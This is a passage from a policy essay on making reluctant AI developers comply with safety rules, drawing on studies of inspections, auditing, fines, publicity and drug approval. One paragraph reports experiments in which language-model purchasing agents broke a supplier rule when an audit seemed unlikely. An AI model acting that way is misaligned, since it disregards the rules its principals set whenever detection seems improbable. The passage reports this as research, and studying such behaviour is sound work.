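A company that thinks incidents like the false police tip are trivial may never look for them, and then a regulator that relies on the company's own reports won't learn about them.

Independent checks matter most when a company disagrees with a rule, because they raise q, the chance of a penalty, without requiring the company to change its mind. A company that believes in a test will run it properly even if nobody checks, but one that thinks it useless will do so only if it expects a hollow test to cost more than a real one. In the earlier European example, a hollow test had an expected cost of $3.4 million and a real one cost $5 million. If better checking raised the chance of a fine for the hollow test from 1% to 2%, its expected cost would rise to $6.4 million and the company would run the real one.

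Checking would achieve much less in California. Even if the state caught every hollow test and imposed the maximum fine, each such test would cost the company only $1.4 million.

### Random workplace inspections

Inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. The effect of these visits is hard to measure because injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year anyway. But California's safety agency also inspected some randomly chosen workplaces in high-injury industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen.

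After an inspection, injuries fell by an average of 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The researchers found no change in sales, payroll, employment, credit ratings or the firms' survival. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its sample, so they built their own comparison group. However, the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

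The same researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces by lottery, which made the comparison fairer. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces. Inspections reduced injuries that kept people off work by about 4% over four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This may be an underestimate, because inspectors also visited about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years. Each inspection cost the agency roughly $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented. The trial again found no significant effect on business.

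Neither study recorded what managers thought of the safety rules. Both counted injuries rather than completed forms, so a firm could not improve its results through better paperwork alone. It could, however, have discouraged workers from reporting injuries. The lack of business losses suggests that a manager who expects a rule to be ruinous may be overestimating c, the cost of complying.

An AI regulator would have a harder job than these inspectors. An inspector can spot a missing saw guard in a single visit, but a weak model evaluation can look sound in a written report.

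### When monitoring stops

Electronic monitoring can continue when no inspector is present. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, examined its effect on hand-washing in hospitals, where staff on average follow the rules less than half the time. The study followed more than 5,200 caregivers at 42 hospitals for over three years, according to *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis.

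Compliance rose after the monitoring began, then gradually declined while it continued. Staats and colleagues found that compliance fell below its original level in units that later stopped monitoring individuals.

Few nurses or doctors think clean hands are pointless, so these were mostly people who accepted the rule's purpose and still neglected it. Monitoring may have replaced their own sense of responsibility, in which case M fell while they were being watched. They may also have taken the end of monitoring as a sign that managers no longer cared. Or the managers who stopped monitoring may already have been losing interest in hygiene.

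If monitoring weakens people's own motives to comply, a regulator risks less by monitoring dissenters, who have little such motive to lose. But dissenters may also respond less to monitoring. *Electronic monitoring increases hand hygiene compliance* (Becker's ASC) reports that the units with the best compliance beforehand improved most. The researchers called monitoring "not a panacea", in a passage quoted by the UCLA Anderson Review, and said it had to fit an organisation's norms, culture and leadership. A regulator should be wary of starting a monitoring programme it can afford for only a year or two.

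### Auditors in Gujarat

A government that lacks inspectors can require companies to hire private auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Under the rules, the authorities can cut off the water and electricity of a plant that submits no audit, and can disqualify an auditor who files inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some audits cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the readings, so auditors probably made up some of the figures.

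Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test another arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly selected half of 473 plants for a new system, under which each plant had to use an auditor assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit. An independent agency made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate the back-checks showed them to be.

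Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it, perhaps because a very clean result would have attracted attention. The new system reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement seems to have come from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

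Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

The experiment did not measure managers' opinions of the pollution limits, but nothing in the new system was meant to change those opinions. Industry had recently sued to abolish the audits, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on them. So at least some managers probably thought the audits pointless, yet pollution fell when auditors began reporting honestly. In the decision rule, F stayed the same and q rose.

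The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. A regulator that copied only the central fund might see less improvement.

### When a developer pays its evaluator

AI developers usually choose their own outside evaluators, much as Gujarat's plants chose their auditors. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer that would drop it after a bad report. The evaluator can keep that $2 million by softening its findings. If a second team repeated one evaluation in five, and an evaluator caught softening its findings lost $15 million of other work, softening would cost the evaluator $3 million on average, more than the $2 million it would lose by reporting honestly.

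Repeating an evaluation does not always reveal that it was too easy. Two instruments at the same factory pipe should give similar readings, so a second pollution measurement is a fairly conclusive check on the first. A second team could show that an evaluator had invented a model's score, but if the test was too easy, the team would get the same reassuring score. To reveal that problem, it would need the freedom to design a harder test.

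*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an official body to oversee the auditors. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from such a system, but the Gujarat results support several of their proposals.

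They also describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and the best current practice reaches only the first level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Today's audits therefore work better for a company that wants to find its own mistakes than for one that sees the audit as a nuisance.

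### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic was starting with METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, the AI safety organisations Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

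| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, on a continuing basis | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo for four months and a Transluce team for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Whatever the agreed scope of each assessment requires |
| Contact with staff | Embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees | Apollo can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved |
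| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not block publication. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company could require redactions. The time limits at OpenAI appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

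METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in the first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could give the same explanation. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that they are taking much of the report on trust.

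OpenAI's terms drew more criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee without approval contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

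Under terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A dissenting company could still use this rule to keep an engineer's warning out of a report, but readers could learn that it had refused to confirm something.

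Who should pay evaluators remains unsettled. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company says it expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Unlike a small audit firm in Gujarat, Accenture has a large reputation to protect, but it could also lose a valuable relationship with Anthropic.

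METR's independence is also disputed. A month before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies. METR had already disclosed those ties. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR.

The most serious of these problems is that a company that thinks safety rules unnecessary can revoke access. Both companies made their commitments voluntarily, and as Mowshowitz noted, nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Their pledges under a White House accord to work with outside evaluators were not legally binding. A developer that considered safety evaluations pointless could decline to invite anyone or end the arrangement after the first unwelcome report. The two programmes are useful evidence of how much access is practical, but not of how a company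 would treat assessors it did not want.

### Employees who take the rule seriously

Employees can report incidents to the authorities without being asked. An engineer who accepts the purpose of a safety rule may know about an incident that the executives dismissed as trivial. If ten employees know about it and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. That is far above the 6% at which the European company with a $20 million cost of reporting would choose to report the incident itself.

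Employees influence one another's decisions about whether to speak up. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew about the dragging of a pedestrian that the company left out of its reports. People who see colleagues keep quiet may decide that silence is normal, or that speaking up would end their careers.

SB 53 is meant to reduce the second fear. It forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities or a manager with power to act about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously within the company. But the law covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed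 eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

This definition works badly for a dissenting company, which has little reason to employ people to assess a danger it considers imaginary, so the law protects fewer of its staff. An engineer who finds a problem while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects employees who report suspected illegality, but a company that promised very little in its framework may have done nothing illegal.

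Most employees who care about safety will never contact a regulator, but they may argue inside the company for more careful work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

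Legal duties can give these employees an argument that does not depend on their executives' opinions, as Kagan and Scholz's safety managers had found. The review offers some support for this. Practitioners in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and often traced their awareness to EU rules such as GDPR, the data protection law. Practitioners in Germany described formal requirements, shaped partly by regulation, for explaining how models work. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build this kind of expertise before a law takes effect.

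In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise. Some practitioners worried that documentation was becoming a compliance exercise. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, and people who agree to discuss responsible AI probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments.

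A precise duty is likely to help such employees more than a vague one. If the law only requires a company to "consider" biological risks, an executive can say that it has. An employee who asks for specialists to test each new model for a month has a much stronger case if the law requires it.

### The EU AI Office

Information from auditors and employees is of little use unless officials can read and act on it. The regulator in Gujarat had treated its review of audits largely as a formality because it assumed the audits were inaccurate.

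The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reported that developers of the most powerful models also had to answer questions about their systemic-risk duties. The office also opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints and for companies that build on other developers' models, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, described the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

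A request for information mostly produces the company's own account, so it has the same weakness as a safety framework or an incident report. The AI Office can also evaluate models itself, but *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff. Apollo has six people spending four months on one group of questions at one company. At that rate, 36 people could complete 18 such assessments a year if they did nothing else.

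That could be enough if the AI Office chose some of its targets at random. If ten developers each submitted five evaluations a year, the office could match Gujarat's 20% back-check rate by repeating ten of the 50, which would leave some time for other work. The large company in the European example would prefer the real test once a hollow one carried about a 1.5% chance of a fine. At a 20% back-check rate, officials could reach that chance by recognising and fining about one in 13 of the hollow tests they repeated. They would still need staff who know what to look for, since New York City's officials found one potential violation of the hiring-audit law where state auditors found 17.

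## Penalties, escalation and publicity

Catching a hollow test changes a company's conduct only if its managers care about the penalty that follows. The decision rule assumes they treat a 5% chance of a $300 million fine as a $15 million cost. Researchers who asked managers about penalties found little sign that they calculate this way.

### What managers know about penalties

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, chose eight serious pollution cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicised in 2000. They telephoned 233 firms in the same industries and areas. Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% remembered a fine against some other company, and 63% said news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most often they reviewed their environmental programmes,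 and about a third installed new equipment.

Fear does not seem to explain these reactions, because neither the perceived chance of being caught and fined nor the expected size of the fine predicted whether a firm had acted. Respondents also knew little about the size of the fines. Of those who estimated the fine in their industry's case, 68% guessed too low by a factor of about ten.

Thornton and colleagues concluded that news of a penalty mostly reminds firms to check their own compliance and reassures them that cheating competitors get caught. Neither effect has much influence on a dissenting actor, because it has no commitment to be reminded of and, in a non-strategic setting, no competitors to worry about. The sample also contained few dissenters, since only about 6% of respondents thought the penalty in their industry's case was too harsh. The researchers suspected that firms that knew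 they were breaking the law might respond more directly to threats, but their survey could not test this.

*Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) compared the views of the heads of 410 Australian nursing homes with inspectors' ratings of each home on 31 standards. The heads estimated how likely the authorities were to detect serious failures, how likely each punishment was and how bad it would be, for punishments ranging from a $2,000 fine to the loss of all federal funding. Neither the perceived certainty nor the perceived severity of punishment explained how well homes complied. Homes whose heads expected state officials to detect failures complied slightly better (a correlation of about 0.1), but expecting federal officials to detect them was not associated with compliance.

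Braithwaite and Makkai found that penalties had no significantly stronger effect on directors who thought little of the standards. They measured how desirable and practical each director thought the standards were, to check whether including directors who believed in them had masked an effect limited to those who doubted them.

That is discouraging for anyone hoping to deter dissenters, but the study has weaknesses. Directors of badly run homes have more reason to expect punishment, which could hide a real deterrent effect in a survey taken at a single time. Some directors admitted they were guessing. Most homes also complied fairly well, with an average score of 26 out of 31.

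Studies of what firms do are more encouraging than studies of what managers expect. *OSHA enforcement and workplace injuries* (1990) used records from 6,842 American manufacturing plants and found that inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reduced later injuries at the plants inspected. California's random inspections had a similar effect. Enforcement can therefore work even when managers' estimates of the penalty do not explain their behaviour. When an inspector points out an unguarded saw, the manager has a specific problem to fix and may fix it without working out the expected fine.

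### Small firms and large ones

Penalties also matter more to some firms than to others. For *Motivating Management* (2004), Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan interviewed managers at 34 American chemical and electroplating companies. The electroplaters, which coat metal parts, had a median of 32 employees. Ninety per cent of them thought the threat of fines and jail was a powerful motive in their industry, and 60% thought their only choices were to comply or close. At most of the chemical companies with more than 1,000 employees, managers said that fines had no important effect on the company. One of these managers called fines minimal and said, "It's the publicity that's the concern."

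Even the electroplaters who feared punishment rarely calculated the risks of breaking a rule. Years of inspections had convinced them that violators eventually get caught, so they simply accepted each new regulation. Gunningham and colleagues called this "implicit general deterrence". Thornton and colleagues thought that well-publicised penalties might matter more in the early years of a regulatory programme, before firms have formed this habit. A new AI law has no history of inspections behind it, so if they are right, a regulator that ignores the first few violations could teach companies that violators get away with it.

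In the larger survey, firms with at least 100 employees were more likely to report acting on news of a penalty. This need not contradict the interviews. A five-person plating shop may be terrified by the news but have nothing to review, whereas a firm with a compliance department can order a review whenever it reads about a fine, even if it isn't especially afraid.

Only large AI developers owe the full duties under California's SB 53. A $1 million penalty for a company with $10 billion in turnover is proportionate to a $100 penalty for a business with $1 million in turnover. Europe's 3% maximum would cost that smaller business $30,000, the kind of sum that worried the electroplaters.

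### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also make compliance worse. In 1998, parents at a group of private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, often arrived after the four o'clock closing time, and a teacher had to stay behind. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) had six randomly chosen centres charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were at least ten minutes late. Four other centres charged nothing.

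| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | With the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled after the childcare centres began fining parents, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The popular explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but with the fine they felt they were paying for a service. John Braithwaite feared a similar effect in industry, arguing in *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* that putting a price on harm weakens the moral force of law.

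Gneezy and Rustichini proposed instead that, because the contract did not mention lateness, parents may have feared that repeated delays would lead to something serious, such as the centre excluding their child. Once the fine was introduced, parents could infer that nothing worse would happen. In the decision rule, losing a sense of guilt lowers M, while learning that the punishment is mild lowers the actor's estimate of F.

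This second explanation should worry a regulator more when companies think the rule is unnecessary. A company that thinks a test is pointless feels little guilt about skipping it, but may fear consequences it cannot predict. Once a statute caps the penalty at $1 million, the company's lawyers can tell it the most it would have to pay under that law for skipping the test. Other laws can still have consequences the company did not predict, as California's nuisance suit against OpenAI shows.

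*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment in ten centres and recorded each family's behaviour. Lateness rose again, most of all among families that had been late most often beforehand. Those parents may have cared least about closing time to begin with, which would make them the study's closest equivalent to dissenters.

The effect does not always appear. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining parents who were late to collect children from its leisure centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014) found in *La construction d'une sanction* that late pick-ups fell 40%, from about 159 a month to 96. The town had involved parents in designing the scheme and had explained that lateness was hard on the staff. It scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the family's income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort, so parents had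 no reason to think the fine was the worst that could happen. However, the study compared one year with the next, so other changes may have contributed.

For *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to online participants and asked how late they would expect to be. Fines reduced the expected lateness and did not change participants' moral views of it. People's predictions about themselves are weaker evidence than records of when they arrive, but the traffic-light experiments, which measured behaviour, also gave little sign that a weak penalty undermines respect for a rule. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have kept parents punctual. A penalty seems most likely to backfire when it is small and fixed, with no more serious penalty to follow.

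Some AI agents have shown the same pattern. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants that were told to watch costs and to use only suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the same amount a violation would save, compliance fell to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for Gemma 4, while five models still complied every time. Gemini returned to 100% when the instructions described a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so only the large differences are meaningful.

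### When force drives out willingness

Compulsion can put people off something they would have done willingly, even if nobody attaches a price to it. Economists call this crowding out. Katrin Schmelz's *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* surveyed 4,799 people in Germany in spring 2020 about measures the government could either recommend or enforce. Many supported a measure less if the government enforced it. This reaction was common for vaccination and a contact-tracing app but rare for masks. It was weaker among people who trusted the government and among those who grew up in East Germany.

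*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* suggests that people respond to the relationship a policy implies. A recommendation implies that they are members of a community, while an enforced rule implies that they are at the bottom of a hierarchy. The same could apply to an engineer who takes pride in careful testing and is then officially ordered to test.

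Climate policy provoked an even stronger reaction. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) surveyed 3,306 Germans and found strong negative responses to enforced limits on things such as home heating and eating meat, even among those who would have adopted greener habits by choice. Mother Jones (2026) reported that the loss of support caused by compulsion was 52% greater for the climate measures than for the Covid ones.

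Compulsion could weaken the willingness of a company that already tests its models but objects to the official tests, as Meta might say of itself. If the company then abandoned its own programme and did only what the law required, the mandate could reduce the amount of useful testing. This risk doesn't arise with a company that would never have tested voluntarily. A regulator can lower the risk by accepting a company's own test if it is at least as demanding as the standard one.

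These surveys recorded what people said rather than what they did, and asked about people's own bodies and homes. A manager may feel less strongly about a test that other employees carry out. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* accepts that a government may need mandates despite crowding out, and notes that people who trust the government oppose enforcement less.

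### From persuasion to incapacitation

Relying only on fines may alienate companies that are willing to comply, but persuasion alone may not work on the rest. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed combining the two. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to a harsher measure only if the company does not respond, and returns to milder measures when it does. They drew the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base because most cases should end there.

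The table applies their steps to a developer that has skipped a required test. AI developers generally do not hold licences, so the table lists bans instead of licence suspension or revocation.

| Step | What the regulator does | Who is likely to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explains the danger and hears objections | A principled objector with an open mind |
| Warning letter | Sets a deadline and names the next step | An incompetent organisation, or one ready to capitulate |
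| Civil penalty | Fines the company more than it saved | An amoral calculator |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutes the company or its managers | Managers who shrug off fines that the company pays |
| Temporary ban | Stops sales of the model until the company runs the test | A company that would rather pay than obey |
| Permanent ban | Removes the company from the market | Nobody needs to |

Persuasion suits a company that objects to a rule on principle, which Kagan and Scholz call a political citizen, because officials can answer the company's complaint or change the rule. If officials start with a fine instead, they confirm the company's view that the regulator is unreasonable, and may turn a dispute about one test into resistance to the whole law.

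An amoral calculator has no complaint for officials to answer. It loses almost nothing by talking to them, so it can agree with everything they say and carry on as before. In one of the pollution cases that Thornton and colleagues used, a metal plater in Denver kept discharging metals into the sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years, which had evidently stopped meaning anything to it.

The threat of later steps can still make a calculating company cooperate at the first one. Suppose a required test would cost the company $5 million, a temporary ban would cost it $200 million, and officials would have to escalate four times to impose the ban. If the company puts the chance of each escalation at one in two, the chance of a ban is one in 16 and the expected cost is $12.5 million, so it would save money by running the test. If it puts each chance at one in five, the chance of a ban is one in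 625 and the expected cost is $320,000. Leaving aside any fines along the way, the company would then save money by continuing to talk with officials instead of running the test.

Unlike every step below it, the permanent ban takes away the company's ability to do harm, so it does not depend on changing anybody's mind. Ayres and Braithwaite called this incapacitation. It is the only step that works on a company that is indifferent to both reasons and money.

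### Where escalation breaks down

The approach assumes that the regulator and the company will meet many times. Nursing-home inspectors come back, but an AI developer may have released its next model before officials have finished exchanging letters about the last one. Persuasion is also a poor first step when the first failure could be a catastrophe. If a company has skipped a test of whether its model could help with biological weapons, officials may need to impose a ban first and discuss it afterwards.

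Companies must also believe that the regulator would use the top step. Cutting off all of a nursing home's funding hurts its residents, and withdrawing a popular AI model would disrupt hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong. A company whose product is hard to do without may reasonably expect that officials will not impose such a penalty. The Australian government could more believably threaten to stop paying for a home's new residents while continuing to fund the existing ones. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from taking on new customers.

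Ayres and Braithwaite's approach is attractive because officials do not need to know in advance which kind of dissenter they face. They can start with persuasion and see how the company responds, but this works only if they can recognise a genuine response. Otherwise they will leave alone a calculating company that looks cooperative because it files a hollow report, and punish a more honest one that openly refuses the test on principle. To avoid this, officials need something like Gujarat's back-checks before they decide that persuasion has succeeded.

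Escalation can also look unfair. Suppose two developers skip the same test, and one apologises and gets a warning letter while the other argues and gets a fine. The second will say that officials punished it for disagreeing. Publishing the deadlines and the conditions for each step in advance would make that complaint less plausible, but a developer that weighs penalties against the benefits of delay would then know exactly how long it could wait.

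### Publicity

A regulator can make a penalty harsher by publicising it. In 2009 OSHA began issuing a press release when the penalties against a workplace passed a cut-off of roughly $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cut-off had committed similar violations, but OSHA usually publicised only those above. The economist Matthew Johnson used this difference in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) to compare what happened at other nearby workplaces in the same industry after publicised and unpublicised penalties.

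Where OSHA had issued a press release about one workplace, others complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement in compliance as one press release. Those inspections would cost about $714,000 at roughly $3,400 each, the cost per visit in the federal lottery study.

A press release about a neighbour shows managers what could happen to their own reputation. It gives them no new reason to agree with the safety rules, though the study did not measure what they thought of the rules. In the decision rule, the bad publicity adds to the loss from being caught, and can do so even when the law caps the fine.

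Press releases do not always get wide coverage. Thornton and colleagues searched for coverage of 40 EPA announcements and found that only ten had received wide attention, generally those with a fine above $4 million or a very long prison sentence. OSHA's announcements could work with local coverage because the employers that improved were nearby. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is well below $4 million, but reporters already follow the leading AI companies closely. The false tip to the Philadelphia police made national news without any penalty.

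Large firms have good reason to fear this attention. The big chemical companies in the interviews worried that angry neighbours would block their permits and customers would go elsewhere. Gunningham and colleagues describe such firms as protecting a "social license", the public acceptance they need to operate. To keep it, many did more than the law required. People in the industry also remembered the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and showed how quickly public acceptance could disappear.

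Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009), in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, found almost no social pressure on small American trucking firms to cut pollution. Their lorries emit diesel fumes across a wide area, so no neighbourhood has reason to blame any one firm. Managers' decisions about pollution depended on the economics of their part of the market, and the researchers thought significant improvement was unlikely without strong direct regulation.

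The leading AI developers are large and well known, like the chemical companies. But a skipped test, like the fumes from a lorry, affects no particular neighbourhood and has no identifiable victims. Public pressure on AI companies is therefore likely to be weakest while a test could still prevent an incident, and to peak only after one has happened.

### Customers who share the company's doubts

Publicity hurts a company only if somebody it depends on disapproves of what it did. One electroplater said that customers looked at the quality of the plating and that "environmental performance doesn't matter to them". An AI developer could be in the same position. If it sells coding tools to engineers who think AI-assisted biological attacks are unrealistic, a press release about a skipped biology test may not lose it any sales. The publicity might even attract customers who admire the company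 for ignoring a rule they consider silly, which would weaken the case for complying.

Few companies depend only on people who agree with them. Some of the electroplaters supplied aerospace and car manufacturers, which insisted on good environmental practice because their own reputations were at stake. A bank or hospital that buys an AI model may not want to explain to its own regulators why its supplier skips safety tests. An AI developer also needs to recruit staff and get permission for data centres. A regulator that wants to shame a sceptical company should therefore find out which of these groups take the rule seriously and make sure they hear about any breach.

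Publicity works better against a company that fakes a test than against one that openly refuses it with its customers' approval. Customers who think a test worthless may not care that the company skipped it, but they may care a good deal that it claimed to have run it. Cruise lost its California permits partly because officials said it had misrepresented what its car did. When a company refuses openly, the regulator has to rely on penalties large enough to hurt the company, or on its power to keep the product off the market.

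## Making permission depend on the safety measure

Under an approval gate, the law forbids an activity until an authority or an approved body has accepted the safety evidence. This lets a regulator keep a product off the market before anything has gone wrong. Most countries require such approval for new medicines and airliners.

If a company must show that it has done a safety test before it can release a model, the product stays off the market while the company and the regulator argue, so delay hurts the company more than the regulator. If the company can release the model first, the regulator has to discover and prove that a test was missing or superficial. Making permission depend on the test also makes the company's opinion of it matter less. An experienced driver who moves abroad may think a second driving test absurd but take it anyway because she wants the licence.

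### The value of access

A company that expects to pass a safety test will run it as long as the test costs less than the profit the company expects from lawful access to the market. For example, it would spend $5 million to test a model that would earn $500 million.

The company could also release the model without permission. Suppose officials have a chance q of stopping it before it earns anything, and would then fine it F. Ignoring its other motives, the company does better to run the test if

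c ≤ q(V + F)

If q is one half, the expected loss from skipping the test is about $250 million when permission depends on the test, compared with $0.5 million when only California's maximum fine of $1 million is at stake. Even a 1% chance of being stopped would justify the test. The real chance would probably be much higher, because a company can hardly sell a model in secret.

If the model earns its $500 million evenly over ten months before a newer one replaces it, each month spent waiting for a review costs $50 million. A three-month review would raise c from $5 million to $155 million, and the chance of being stopped would have to be at least 31%.

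The company may also try to get permission with a hollow test costing $0.4 million. Suppose that a rejection forces it to run the real test and wait another month. If examiners reject one hollow test in ten, submitting one costs $5.9 million on average, so the real test is cheaper. If they reject only one in twenty, the average falls to about $3.2 million and the company will submit the hollow test.

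### How a drug gets approved

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then sends the results to the FDA and may start human trials after 30 days unless the agency objects. Early trials look for a safe dose in a small group, and later ones usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company submits all the results, and the FDA checks the analysis, may inspect the factory, and then approves the drug or explains what is missing. For a standard application, the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting it for review.

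The thalidomide case shows how this works when a company thinks the examiners are being unreasonable. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. At that time an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the examiner, kept finding the safety evidence inadequate, and the company complained to her superiors. In November 1961 doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application a few months later. Kelsey could block approval for as long as the evidence was insufficient, without having to persuade the company or prove that the drug was dangerous.

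Even so, about 20,000 Americans took thalidomide. The company had given it to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, which the law allowed with very little supervision. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on experimental drugs and required the FDA to actively approve a drug before a company could sell it.

### The Titan submersible

The American company OceanGate also used a research exemption. On 18 June 2023 its submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it.

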